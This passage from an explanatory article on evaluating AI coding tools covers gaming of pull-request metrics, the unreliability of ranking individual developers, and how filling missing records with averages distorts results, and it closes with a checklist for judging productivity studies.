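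A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target. He and colleagues looked for signs of gaming at the company that ordered its developers to double their merged pull requests. Output barely changed when the order was issued and rose when each developer began using AI, whereas developers padding their numbers would have started at once. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than pull requests as a whole, so the extra ones were not mainly routine chores. Effort is one likely reason for the difference from Amazon, since a single command can use up tokens but somebody has to write and merge a pull request. Even so, the number of merged pull requests doubled while people reviewed a smaller share of the code, which the count did not capture.

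### Ranking individuals

A measure that works for 200 people can be nearly useless for judging one. If two equally productive developers each average 8.4 merged pull requests a month, and only chance changes the monthly number, their counts will differ by four or more in over a third of months. A manager comparing the counts would rank one developer well above the other in those months. Differences between tasks widen the gap further. Forsgren and colleagues say that activity counts should never be used alone to reward or penalise developers, partly because they omit work like mentoring and helping a colleague with a difficult problem.

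Ranking developers also means judging them on incomplete records. A developer who normally merges 8.8 pull requests a month, but spends four of the trial's eight weeks on parental leave, averages 4.4 a month in the data. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report a lawsuit alleging a similar problem on a large scale. The employees allege that Meta chose people for layoffs using activity monitoring, token dashboards and computer-assisted rankings, and that staff on protected leave could not accumulate many of the scores. Meta says the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

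The hypothetical company's plan bars managers from seeing any individual's records. This protects the developers and the trial, because people who expect to be ranked will accept suggestions they don't want and give guarded survey answers.

### Missing records

Counting leave as zero can distort a result, and so can filling gaps in the records with averages. In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity*, Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues (2026) followed 21 developers at a consulting firm before and after the firm introduced Copilot and an internal chatbot. They filled missing fields in the task-tracking data with the average for the sprint (a work period of two or three weeks) and checked the result against what developers said about their progress. The paper doesn't report how many values they filled in.

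Replacing missing data with averages makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose only 24 of the invented company's 40 teams had complete records, and those 24 gave the difference of 0.4 with its interval from −0.2 to 1.0. If the analyst gave each of the other 16 teams its group's average, the difference would still be 0.4, but the calculated interval would shrink to about 0.05 to 0.75. The company would then announce a gain in productivity because the interval excluded zero, even though the filled-in averages added no information.

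Filling gaps can also bias the result, because records are rarely missing at random. Suppose a team completes ten tasks, of which six have a recorded size averaging 5 points and four are 1-point jobs that nobody recorded. The true total is 34 points, but filling the gaps with the average gives 50. If the team starts recording everything once a study begins, its output will seem to fall by about a third. Checking filled values against developers' own accounts, as Tomaz and colleagues did, means the records and the survey are no longer independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence.

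Separately, the study's main result could reflect larger estimates rather than more work. In the one project used for this measure, completed story points (the team's own estimates of the size of its tasks) rose by 59%, from 281 to 447. Planned points rose much more, from 447 to 1,155, so the share of planned points the team finished fell from 63% to 39%. The paper reports significance tests for planned and unfinished points but not for completed ones. If the team had begun to call a typical task 8 points instead of 5, completed points would have risen by 60% with no extra work. The number of lines committed did not clearly change. Tomaz and colleagues conclude that each line had become more valuable, but larger estimates would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the teams' growing experience could explain the rise, but they had no comparison group to test this.

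The firm also excluded seven of its ten candidate projects: three because it could not extract their records, two because of client confidentiality, and two because their teams were hard to reach and seemed unlikely to engage. The remaining three had good records and willing teams, and may have been better run than the others.

Vendors' dashboards also have gaps. GitHub's reports leave out teams with fewer than five Copilot users. Its "adoption multiplier" compares the pull requests of engaged users with those of "passive" users, who used a qualifying feature on fewer than two of the past 28 days. The passive group can include regular users of chat and, presumably, anyone on a month's leave. Suppose 80 engaged developers and 10 passive ones merge 8 pull requests each, while another 10 passive developers are on leave and merge none. The passive average is 4, so the multiplier is 2, even if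 Copilot has no effect.

A team with missing records should count them separately for each group and period, calculate the result without them, and then repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values in their place. If the conclusion changes between these calculations, the records can't support it.

### A checklist for someone else's evaluation

1. Did the evaluators choose their measures and thresholds before they saw the results?
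2. Which features did people have? A result for chat or agents says little about completion.
3. Who decided which developers got the tool? If the developers did, look for differences that existed beforehand.
4. What happened over the same period to similar people without the tool?
5. Does each rate come with a rule for what counted as shown, written or kept, and after how long?
6. How many people did the evaluators ask, how many answered, and would the conclusion survive if the rest disagreed?
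7. Does the headline number have its own margin of error, or does the reported test belong to a different number?
8. If the evaluators found no effect, could their study have detected one large enough to matter?
9. How many records were missing, from which groups, and what did the evaluators put in their place?
10. Did anyone set the measure as a target, or rank people by it, while the evaluators were collecting data?
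11. Do the comments and the usage records cover the same people and the same weeks?
12. Does the conclusion claim more than the measure covers, such as "productivity" from a count of accepted suggestions?
13. Who paid for the evaluation, and do they sell the tool?
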